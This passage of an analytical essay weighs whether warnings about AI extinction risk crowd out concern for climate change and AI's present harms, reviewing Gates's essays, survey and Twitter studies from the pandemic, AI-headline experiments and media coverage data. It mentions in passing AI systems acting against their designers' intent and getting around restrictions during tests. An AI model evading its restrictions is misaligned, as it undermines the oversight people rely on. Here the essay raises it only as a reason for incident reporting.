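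This reasoning, which doesn't depend on blame, gives some support to critics who want Musk to work on Tesla's software. Only Tesla could write the update that might have made a difference in some of the poor-visibility crashes. But Musk also founded an AI company, xAI, in 2023, so he can change how some advanced AI is built. Choosing between work at Tesla and work at xAI is therefore harder than choosing between Tesla's software and a speech about AI.

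Leaders' control over their own products matters less when rivals can undo the benefit. If Tesla gives drivers an earlier warning in fog, its customers are safer whatever other carmakers do. But if an AI company holds back a dangerous system for a year and a competitor releases a similar one after a month, the danger is delayed by only a month. The head of an AI company may therefore do more good by persuading competitors and governments to accept a common rule, even though he can change his own training runs immediately. The delay could still help if it makes a common rule easier to agree on.

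### Gates turns the question on climate spending

Gates published *Three tough truths* in October 2025, shortly before the UN climate conference in Belém. He argued that some climate spending was taking money from better uses, whereas Musk's critics had accused Musk of drawing attention away from the climate. Gates called climate change a serious problem that would not end civilization, and wrote that a "doomsday outlook" had led campaigners to focus too much on near-term emissions.

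Gates's argument was about aid to the poorest countries, which had never exceeded 1% of rich countries' budgets and was shrinking. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, was going to have 25% less money over the next five years than over the previous five. Gates compared the roughly 500,000 people a year who die from excessive heat with the about 8 million who die from health problems linked to poverty. He also described a low-income country that banned synthetic fertilizer to cut emissions, where harvests then collapsed and food prices soared.

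Gates wanted to judge every climate project by the same test as a vaccine, the cost of saving or improving a life. Gavi had spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, or about $1,160 per death prevented. That is an average, but a donor needs to know the cost of saving the next life, which will be higher if the children who still lack vaccines live in remote villages or war zones. It would probably still be low, since other estimates Gates cites put the cost of a life saved by vaccines below $5,000.

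Elsewhere in the essay, Gates says that we should deal with climate change, disease and poverty "in proportion to the suffering they cause". That rule gives the same answer as funding whatever saves the most lives per dollar if the problems are equally tractable and every doubling of money solves the same share of each, as in the example where A ends up with five times B's money. The rules differ when one problem is much easier to solve. This seems true of some diseases, judging by Gates's figures for vaccines, so they should get more than a proportional share.

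Gates still supported climate policy. He was putting more of his own money into clean energy, which he considered a good investment because cheap clean technology would eventually lower emissions everywhere. He also argued that better health and higher incomes protect people from the effects of climate change. He cited University of Chicago researchers who found that projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half when the projections account for poor countries' expected economic growth.

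### Would less climate spending free money for vaccines?

Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the research group Berkeley Earth, agreed with Gates that aid cuts were a catastrophe but thought Gates had misunderstood where climate money is spent. In his essay, reposted as Skeptical Science's *On the Gates climate memo*, he points out that middle- and high-income countries do most of the world's clean-energy spending within their own borders. If the United States stopped subsidizing wind farms, it probably wouldn't send the savings to African clinics.

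Gates replied to his critics that rich countries often have to choose between climate and health in their aid budgets. e-mc2.gr's *Scientists criticize ‘straw man’ arguments in Bill Gates climate memo* quotes him calling this "a numeric game in a world with very finite resources". NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand on International Public* (2026) reports that development aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record, and that the United States accounted for 70% of the drop.

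Gates and Hausfather can both be right because they are talking about different budgets. An aid ministry with a fixed sum for Malawi must choose between a solar plant and a vaccination programme, but a German family that buys a heat pump is not taking money from Malawi. Hausfather would put adaptation ahead of cutting emissions in the poorest countries, so the dispute is mainly about whether Gates's conclusion extends beyond them. The least-developed countries received less than 2% of the world's climate finance in 2024. Gates has a good case about much of that money, but it doesn't show that the rest would do more good elsewhere, because nobody has offered to move it.

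The same test applies to money for AI risk. If a foundation divides a fixed budget between AI safety and the climate, more money for one means less for the other. If an AI company spends more on testing its systems, the money probably comes out of its computing budget or its profits, not out of climate funding.

Katharine Hayhoe, chief scientist at The Nature Conservancy, objected to treating climate change as a separate problem. In Axios' *How Bill Gates is reframing the climate change debate* (2025), she said the content of Gates's memo was "mostly really great" but that she would have framed it radically differently. At a panel discussion transcribed in Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), she said Gates saw the climate as the last in a long row of buckets, after poverty, hunger and disease. She would call it the hole in every bucket, because warming makes the others harder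 to fill.

Her image of a leaking bucket is useful because it exposes a real mistake in accounting. If a drought leaves children malnourished and they die of diarrhoea, the formula should count those deaths as part of the harm from warming. But repairing the hole isn't always the best use of the next dollar. If a bucket loses 5% of its water and the repair will take thirty years, a thirsty family should probably pour in more water while someone else starts on the repair. The best choice depends on how large the hole is, what a repair costs and how soon it would work.

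Hausfather also pointed out that the emissions expected to cause about 2.7°C of warming could cause more than 4°C, so a calculation based only on the most likely outcome can understate the harm. Suppose that 2.7°C would do 10 units of harm and 4°C would do 100, and that the worse outcome has a 10% chance. The expected harm is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 units, almost twice the 10 units from the most likely outcome alone. People who worry about AI also argue that an unlikely outcome can dominate the calculation, so they can't consistently ignore that argument when it favours work on climate change.

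### Gates puts AI first

Ten months later, in August 2026, Gates published an essay warning that AI would permanently destroy jobs, help criminals and governments do more harm, and replace human relationships. In the abridged version, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, he writes that dealing with AI's effects on fairness and on the most vulnerable people "should be the world's top priority". Pringle (2026) reported the claim the same day in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*.

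Gates was worried mainly about unemployment and injustice, not human extinction. He said much less about the possibility that AI systems might themselves cause harm, though he noted that they already occasionally act in ways their designers did not intend. In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he listed AI control, along with cybersecurity and biology, among several risks that were "flashing either yellow or red".

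*AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (Gates, 2026) makes a strong case that AI risk is important and neglected. AI could affect almost every kind of work, and Gates sees no plan for managing it. Tractability is harder to show. Gates writes that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but he doesn't expect anyone to produce one. He instead wants new national institutions and an international body, partly modeled on nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. He expects that body to take years to build. Nobody can calculate a cost per life saved for an institution that doesn't exist, so work on AI risk could not pass the test that Gates set for climate projects in 2025. That may be a reason to relax the test for new problems, but then climate projects with uncertain benefits deserve the same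 allowance.

Gates's plans reconcile the two essays better than his slogans do. He promises to spend time raising AI with lawmakers, national leaders and the people who build the models. His foundation will promote useful applications of AI, including in Africa, but its top priority has long been health and development in poor countries. An hour with a senator may do more good on AI, since few politicians know much about it and Gates is an authority on software, but a dollar may do more good on vaccines, because his foundation knows how to use money to save lives. A leader can therefore consistently choose one cause for the next hour and another for the next dollar.

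### When one measure serves several dangers

Sometimes a leader doesn't have to choose between problems, because one measure helps with both. Hausfather mentions clean cookstoves, which spare forests and reduce the indoor smoke that kills poor people. The value of such a measure is the sum of the good it does for each problem. In the earlier example where B is the harder problem, a unit of money removes 0.1 units of harm if spent on A and 0.08 if spent on B. A shared project that removes 0.06 from each would remove 0.12 in all, so it would be the best use of the money even though it is only second best for each problem.

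Incident reporting could help make both cars and advanced AI safer. American carmakers must already report certain crashes involving their driving software. A law could also require AI companies to report serious failures, such as a system getting around its restrictions during a test. For either kind of reporting to work, companies need to keep reliable logs, protect employees who come forward, and give investigators data they would rather keep private. NHTSA has had trouble getting complete crash data from Tesla, and regulators could have similar trouble with AI companies.

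Independent testing could also help with both car safety and AI risk. A government that hired people who could examine Tesla's driving software would have some of the expertise to examine other AI systems. Security is perhaps the clearest overlap. Testers who find ways to break into a company's computers can help stop hackers from taking over a fleet of cars or stealing a dangerous AI model.

But the overlap is partial. There are no AI catastrophes on record to count, so testers must look for smaller failures that might lead to one, and they may look for the wrong ones. A law written with cars in mind might also cover only products on sale, but an AI system could be dangerous inside the company before its release. Tests and laws meant to address both car safety and AI risk therefore have to be designed for both.

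### Faster AI or slower AI?

Leaders still face some trade-offs between AI safety and climate. If governments slow AI down to make it safer, they may delay better batteries and cheaper clean steel. Gates expects AI to speed up clean energy research, and in 2025 he cited AI's help as one reason he was confident that affordable zero-carbon technologies would be ready within ten years. In his 2026 essay, he wrote that people need time to prepare for AI's dangers, but also that "the benefits and problems are arriving at the same time".

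A rough calculation shows what the delay might cost the climate. Suppose that a two-year slowdown holds back by two years a set of technologies that would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 4 billion tonnes a year, about a tenth of the present total. The IPCC's best estimate is that a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. The extra warming would be:

2 × 4 billion tonnes × 0.45°C / 1,000 billion tonnes ≈ 0.004°C

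Even if the slowdown held back emissions cuts ten times as large, it would add about 0.04°C of warming. That would still harm people, since small temperature increases affect billions, and slower AI could also delay new medicines. But the added warming is small enough that someone who gives AI catastrophe even a modest probability could accept it, provided that researchers and governments used the two years to make AI safer.

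Governments could reduce the conflict by slowing only the most capable general systems and leaving alone the specialized models that search for battery materials. Gates similarly wants his proposed tax on AI and robots to spare purely beneficial uses. The hard case is a general system that can do research in any field, because the abilities that would let it invent a better battery might also let it build a more dangerous successor.

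## Does worry about AI reduce worry about other dangers?

Critics such as Etzioni fear that warnings about AI will make people care less about other dangers. Psychologists have a theory that would explain this effect, and they had a chance to test it during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### How one worry might displace another

In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people have limited resources for coping with bad events, and that these resources recover with time. If so, it makes sense to prefer getting two pieces of bad news on different days. The psychologist Elke Weber applied a similar idea to climate change, notably in a 2006 paper on why global warming did not yet scare people. Under her "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new worry displaces an old one.

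*Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) summarizes some early evidence that worry about one danger reduces worry about others. Concern about the climate tended to fall in recessions. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, people grew more anxious about nuclear accidents but less anxious about global warming, and even about chemical additives in food. The recessions are weak evidence, because people who lose their jobs may turn against climate policy for fear of higher fuel bills, regardless of how much they can worry about at once. The drop in anxiety about food additives is harder to explain that way.

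A rival hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, holds that attention to one danger lowers attention to others, whether or not worry falls. A third possibility is crowding in, where concern about one danger raises concern about another. *Credible Threat* (Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this might happen because a person who decides that one threat needs a strong government response may conclude that others do too.

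Suppose Maria worries about the climate and then reads that AI might kill everyone. If her worry is finite, she will now worry less about the climate. If her attention is finite but her worry is not, she may stop reading articles about the climate but tell a pollster that she worries about it as much as ever. If crowding in occurs, she concludes from the AI article that governments must control dangerous industries, and she supports climate policy more strongly.

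In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue that AI takes up part of Weber's finite pool of worry, leaving less for climate change. They compare dangers to endangered animals. The public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat. Similarly, it fears Skynet, the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, more readily than a slowly warming planet. Agar and Vilaça distinguish worry raised by new evidence from worry raised by a good film. They think ChatGPT justified a little more worry about superintelligence, but that *Terminator* didn't justify any. The distinction is useful because a shift of worry toward AI does harm only if AI deserves less worry than it gains.

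But they have no data showing that fear of AI has lowered anyone's worry about the climate. In the sentence they quote, Weber says that people's *attention* is "small and very finite", which supports the rival hypothesis at least as well. They also point out that people can divide the worrying. A cancer researcher may leave the climate to others, and 8.1 billion people could together worry about both dangers even if no individual could.

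### Climate worry during the pandemic

COVID-19 was a natural experiment because it gave almost everyone a serious new worry within weeks. If the pool of worry is finite, worry about climate change should have fallen.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. This was an effect size of 0.09, and researchers regard even 0.1 as small. People also became very slightly more likely to accept that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and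 33% COVID-19.

School strikes, wildfires in Australia and a British law on net-zero emissions all made news between the two surveys, and they might have raised concern about the climate enough to hide a drop caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, since only 3% of respondents said that they or a family member had joined the strikes, and people who had heard of the strikes or the fires had not changed their views more than others. A more serious limitation is that the questions were about beliefs, and people can worry less about a danger without changing what they believe about it.

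Gregersen and colleagues compared how 7,998 members of a Norwegian national panel answered "How worried are you about climate change?" in January 2020 and January 2021. Average worry fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, among everyone who answered in each year, including people who answered only once. Worry did not fall significantly among people born in 1980 or later.

If COVID-19 had displaced climate worry, that worry should have fallen most among the people who most feared infection. Gregersen and colleagues found no such link among the 2,065 panel members who were asked about infection. Those who worried more about infection were slightly more worried about the climate. This is good evidence against displacement, though not decisive. Panel members were asked about infection only once, so nobody knows whose fear had grown, and most Norwegians were not very afraid of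 catching the virus. Fear of losing a job could also have reduced climate worry, and a question about infection would not have measured that.

*Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) reports a similar result from a large German panel. Germans became more concerned about their health and the economy but no less concerned about the climate.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured attention and worry separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The study found "limited evidence" for the finite pool of worry. Weber, the psychologist behind the idea, co-wrote the paper.

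In an early poster from the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020) went further, concluding that "worry begets worry". They drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, and found that when a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too. The conclusion may be too strong, because someone having a bad month may worry more about everything without either worry causing the other.

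In April 2020, Bostrom and colleagues randomly assigned 3,203 American adults to a short survey about either the coronavirus or climate change. At the end, 800 of them could tick any of six kinds of research they wanted the government to fund, three for each danger. Those who had answered questions about the climate ticked an average of 1.00 of the three climate options, compared with 0.61 for those who had answered questions about the virus. Of the virus group, 64% ticked no climate options.

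Bostrom and colleagues take this apparent displacement as support for a "worry budget", but nobody in the experiment answered questions about a neutral subject first. The questions about the virus may have lowered support for climate research, or the questions about the climate may have raised it, and the experiment can't show which happened. The same data also suggest some crowding in, because people who supported more pandemic research tended to support more climate research (a correlation of 0.41). This evidence is also weak, because some people simply favor government research in general.

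### Why tweets and surveys disagree

Records of what people did online seem to favour displacement. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans shared 80% fewer links about climate change on Facebook in the spring of 2020. Evensen and colleagues, whose survey results hardly changed, also looked at 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% during its first six months. Only 1.5% of tweets mentioned "covid", too few to have caused this fall just by diluting the others. People were therefore tweeting about the climate less, unless their total tweeting had more than doubled.

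The evidence so far supports only a finite pool of attention, but two political scientists, Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, also measured emotion. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) describes their study of nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021. When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets about it expressed less fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extended the analysis to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022 and allowed for hurricanes, wildfires, press coverage and the 2020 election. The pattern remained, but it weakened in 2021 and again in 2022.

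Climate tweets can become less fearful while surveys find people about as worried as before. One explanation is that the mix of people tweeting changed. Suppose ten activists each post six fearful tweets a week, and forty other users each post one calm tweet, so 60 of the 100 tweets are fearful. Then a pandemic keeps the activists busy, and they post only three each. The fearful share falls to 30 of 70 tweets, or 43%, although no activist is less afraid.

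Surveys also remind people of the subject, so a woman who has not thought about her pension for months may tell a pollster that it worries her a lot. Tweets show what people thought of without a reminder, which makes them better evidence about attention than about worry. The software that scores tweets for emotion also relies on word lists, and it could count a post about clean air over a locked-down city as a drop in fear.

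Sisco and colleagues also found no fall in worry when they collected survey responses throughout the first months of the pandemic. Their surveys could have detected a short dip, such as one in April, that a panel questioned only in January of one year and January of the next would miss.

The surveys are therefore the better guide to worry, and they suggest that the pandemic drew people's attention away from the climate without making them care much less about it. The pandemic closed schools, filled hospitals and killed people's relatives, yet average climate worry in the British and Norwegian panels moved by about a tenth of a point at most. A warning about AI from Musk is a much smaller shock, so it probably wouldn't reduce climate worry much either.

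The comparison with COVID-19 is imperfect because the pandemic was an immediate danger to people's own health, whereas AI risk and climate change are both global and lie largely in the future. Perhaps people can worry about only one threat to civilization at a time, and COVID-19 did not compete with climate change because they didn't see it as one. Or the similarity between AI risk and climate change might make worry about one increase worry about the other. Sisco and colleagues found that seeing COVID-19 and climate change as similar partly explained the link between those two worries. Only a study of worry about AI can settle which effect is larger.

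### A direct test with AI

The closest study so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, and they trace the fear of distraction partly to a 2016 article in *Nature* by Calo and the AI researcher Kate Crawford.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of The New York Times so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in style.

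Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants to rate, for both kinds of danger, how capable AI was of causing each harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

The headlines about existential risk did what one would expect to people's views of existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

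| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

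A P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If the headlines changed nothing, three or four of those would still look significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05, so the adjusted P-values correct for the number of tests.

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the first is clearly more than chance. After reading that AI might destroy humanity, people also thought it more capable of doing ordinary harm, which points to crowding in.

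The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just misses the threshold and is the best evidence for the critics. People who had read about extinction seemed to consider bias or lost jobs less serious, perhaps because almost anything looks small next to extinction. But the third experiment, which included the same question, showed a slight rise. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, so if existential headlines do make immediate harms seem smaller, the effect on those participants was probably less than a fifth of a point out of ten.

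Hoes and Gilardi say in the text of their paper that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a fair description and more cautious than their title. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

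The participants also worried more about immediate harms than about a catastrophe. Whichever headlines they had read, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so. The public already takes problems such as biased algorithms seriously, as critics want it to.

### What the experiments leave out

The result bears much more on Calo and Etzioni, who wanted people to look at AI's present harms, than on Stokes, who wanted them to look at the climate. Hoes and Gilardi compared one danger from AI with another. People who read about rogue AI may come to distrust AI in general, which would raise their ratings of both dangers, but distrust of AI is no reason to worry about climate change. The harms named in the article include bias, misinformation and job losses, but not car crashes, so the result does not test the complaint about Tesla either.

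Hoes and Gilardi asked how important people found "other societal issues", but the main text of their article doesn't list those issues or report the answers. Their data are public, so if climate change was on the list, another researcher could check whether the headlines about extinction made it seem less important.

The exposure was also brief. Participants read five short items and answered immediately, whereas the critics complain of years of speeches, films and front-page stories. Repeated warnings might reduce concern about other dangers even if a single reading doesn't, or people might get used to the warnings and ignore them. The participants also didn't have to choose between dangers. People can give every danger on a list the highest rating, but they have to prioritize when they vote or decide where to donate $100.

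The participants were members of the public, so the findings cannot show how warnings affect the press, legislatures or funders. A senator with time for only one hearing, for example, may drop a subject that still worries her. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes distraction in individuals from the priorities of institutions.

Research on executives is scarcer still. In *The Effect of Coronavirus Exposure on CEO Perceptions of Climate Change*, Zhang and Liu (2022) report that concern about the climate rose among 605 chief executives they claim to have surveyed in Wuhan before and during the pandemic. But they write that 569 of these executives had returned to their home towns for "semester breaks" and the Lunar New Year. Semester breaks are for students and university staff, so it is unclear who answered the survey.

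### Do warnings of extinction move people at all?

If warnings about extinction don't move most people, they are unlikely to reduce worry about other dangers by much. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

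Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have lived through.

The campaigners who ran the test want the public to demand rules for AI, but that gives them no obvious reason to play down extinction, which they take seriously themselves. Their method is a bigger problem, because when people rank messages against one another, one must come last even if all of them are moving. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One clumsy line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a better writer might have improved the score for extinction. The test shows that warnings about jobs work better than warnings about extinction,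 but Hoes and Gilardi's results show that warnings about extinction still change some minds.

Polls show the same gap between worry and attention that appeared during the pandemic. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. But without prompting, respondents ranked AI as a problem below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Internet searches for "AI extinction" also stayed very low, even after the big public warnings of 2023.

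More than ten years after Musk's first warning, AI had not replaced climate change in the public's list of problems. This is evidence against the view that fear of AI has replaced concern for the climate. Talk about AI could still have had a smaller effect, because climate change might have ranked even higher without it. Neither a single poll nor two polls of different people can show whether it would have.

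### A study that would settle it

None of these studies tests whether worry about AI lowers worry about climate change, but an experiment could do so without much difficulty. Researchers would randomly assign people to three groups and have them read a short article every day for two weeks. One group would read warnings about AI, another warnings about the climate, and the third articles about something harmless, such as sport. The third group would provide the neutral comparison that Bostrom and colleagues lacked.

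The researchers would ask everyone how much each danger worried them before the two weeks, just after, and again a month later. To measure attention, they would first ask people to name the most important problem facing the world, without offering a list, and record which news stories they chose to open. They could also give each person $10 to keep or donate to a climate charity or an AI safety charity. People must be free to keep the money because, if they had to split all of it between the two charities, every extra dollar for AI would mean a dollar less for the climate, even if they were no less worried about the climate.

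The study would have to be large, because the effects in the British and Norwegian panels were small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual threshold, each group needs about this many people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For d = 0.1, that is 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people in each group and 4,700 in all. An effect half as large would require four times as many people. Measuring worry beforehand reduces the number somewhat, since researchers can then compare each person's worry before and after.

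If people who read about AI worried less about the climate than people who read about sport, that would support the critics. If the AI readers worried just as much but opened fewer climate stories and named the climate less often, the finite pool of attention would explain the result better. If they gave more to the climate charity, that would suggest crowding in.

Anyone who surveyed a panel in the summer of 2026 and surveyed the same people again that autumn could also treat September's wave of warnings from AI companies as a natural experiment. They would face the same problem as Evensen and colleagues. The flood in Nepal came only days before the warnings began to fill the news, and it may have raised worry about the climate by as much as the talk of AI lowered it. Comparing people who followed the AI story with people who missed it would help a little, but those who read a lot about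 AI probably also read a lot about the flood.

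## Do the press, legislators and funders drop one danger for another?

A newspaper reader can worry about both AI and climate change, but an editor has to choose which goes higher on the front page. Warnings about AI could therefore push climate change off front pages, summit agendas and lists of grants even if, as the surveys suggest, those warnings do little to change people's worries.

### Why institutions have less room than minds

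The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) built a theory of public problems around this limit. In their theory, problems compete for scarce attention in "arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures and foundations. Each arena has a finite carrying capacity. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* gives column space and television airtime as examples. For a legislature, it might be the number of hearings its committees can hold. A problem needs fresh drama to keep its place. The arenas also influence one another. A newspaper series can lead to a hearing, which gives the newspaper another story.

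When the press, legislators or funders have no room for a new problem, they have to drop something to take it up, but it need not be another danger. On Swedish public television's main news programme between 1961 and 2010, a surge of interest in one environmental issue tended to raise coverage of the others. But wars and economic crises have crowded environmental issues out of the news. If AI follows this pattern, warnings that it could cause human extinction might help campaigners against AI's present harms but hurt climate campaigners.

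Attention to AI risk has crowded out another danger only if that danger would otherwise have received more attention. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories a day, three of them about the climate. A year later it prints ten about AI and two about the climate. If the editor moved a climate reporter to the AI desk, AI coverage displaced a climate story. But if she had already dropped that story because readers were bored, and the AI stories replaced football stories, then AI coverage didn't reduce climate coverage. The counts are the same in both cases, so one has to know why she made the change, or at least whether climate coverage began to fall when AI coverage rose.

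### Did talk of extinction starve AI ethics?

After the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023, many critics said that concern about extinction was displacing attention to other problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called long debates about extinction "an absurd use of our time and the public's mindspace". Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. She said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Four researchers writing in the magazine Noema feared that climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises would lose attention. They suggested that this happens because institutions have finite attention and people take cues from each other about where to direct it.

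Late that year, someone who works in AI governance checked the claim about AI's present harms against data. The analysis appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Its author admits to being closer to those who worry about extinction.

The policy record mostly contradicts the critics. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits their complaint better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organizers said that national governments and existing international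 bodies could best handle the nearer harms, which may be true, but leaving a subject to others can also push it off the agenda.

The author then estimated how Google searches for 14 subjects, people and organizations changed with searches about existential risk from AI, allowing for interest in AI generally. Ten of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. For each rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Emily Bender, a linguist critical of AI hype, by 0.4. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3. The author names only copyright as a subject that may have lost attention, but searches for AI ethics also fell, by 0.1, and the 95% interval (−0.24 to −0.02) excludes zero. The copyright result means little because people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI.

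Critics of the extinction warnings also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the warnings as before, and their funding did not fall. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another group that studies present harms, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000.

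These figures don't show what effect the talk of extinction had. ChatGPT had raised interest in everything to do with AI, so present harms might have gained even more attention and money without that talk. The search model is meant to account for this, but the author concedes that it leaves out likely confounders. A lawsuit against an AI company, for instance, could increase searches for copyright and reduce interest in extinction that week. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on some of its grants before the warnings. The analysis does count against the strongest version of the complaint, that campaigners against present harms lost their money and their audience.

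Its last piece of evidence is a parallel with environmentalism, where the author suspects that people who care about older problems do grumble about climate change. In *Paving the way or crowding out?*, Boscarino (2015) examined the charge that American environmental groups had neglected traditional issues such as biodiversity, and found that climate change had moved to the top of their agendas. That alone doesn't show that biodiversity lost out, since a group with a growing income can put the climate first without cutting anything else.

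By the end, the author no longer thought the argument about distraction mattered, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would stop having it. That is partly right, but even a government that rightly puts AI first should want to know what it is giving up.

### AI's present harms since 2023

Later events give the critics little more support. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed measures against both present and catastrophic harms. The Paris summit in February dropped "safety" from its name and devoted much of its programme to work, innovation and public uses of AI. In October 2025 ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme on subjects such as jobs, education and democracy. The press has not fixated on extinction either. In a sample of news from 27 countries, AI's harms to society received the most coverage, and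 existential risks ranked fifth of six categories.

A subtler kind of displacement could still occur inside government. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts press reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and finds that some are growing relative to others. But it tracks each theme's share of the total, so when one share rises another has to fall, even if newspapers are printing more about every theme. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that a harm has been neglected.

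Swoboda and colleagues consider one kind of distraction plausible. Technology executives who become prominent in the debate over AI risk may resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, which could delay action on present harms. But the executives' lobbying would cause that delay, and they can lobby against regulation without mentioning extinction. Swoboda and colleagues add that rules aimed at present harms may also lower the chance of a catastrophe.

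### How far has climate coverage fallen?

*How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025*, a report by the watchdog group Media Matters, reports that the American networks ABC, CBS and NBC aired 505 minutes of climate coverage that year, down 35% from 771 minutes in 2024. They had aired more than 1,300 minutes in each of 2021 and 2022. Media Matters found in a separate count that the three networks gave the 2025 UN climate conference a total of two minutes.

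The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO), based at the University of Colorado Boulder, tracks climate coverage in newspapers, radio and television in 59 countries. Its *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) reports that worldwide coverage in 2025 was 14% lower than in 2024 and 38% lower than at its peak in 2021. MeCCO's *We live in troubled times* (2026) reports that coverage in the first five months of 2026 was 35% lower than in the same months of 2025. After heat waves arrived in Europe, coverage in August was only 2% lower than a year earlier, and coverage in the European Union was 33% higher, according to MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026).

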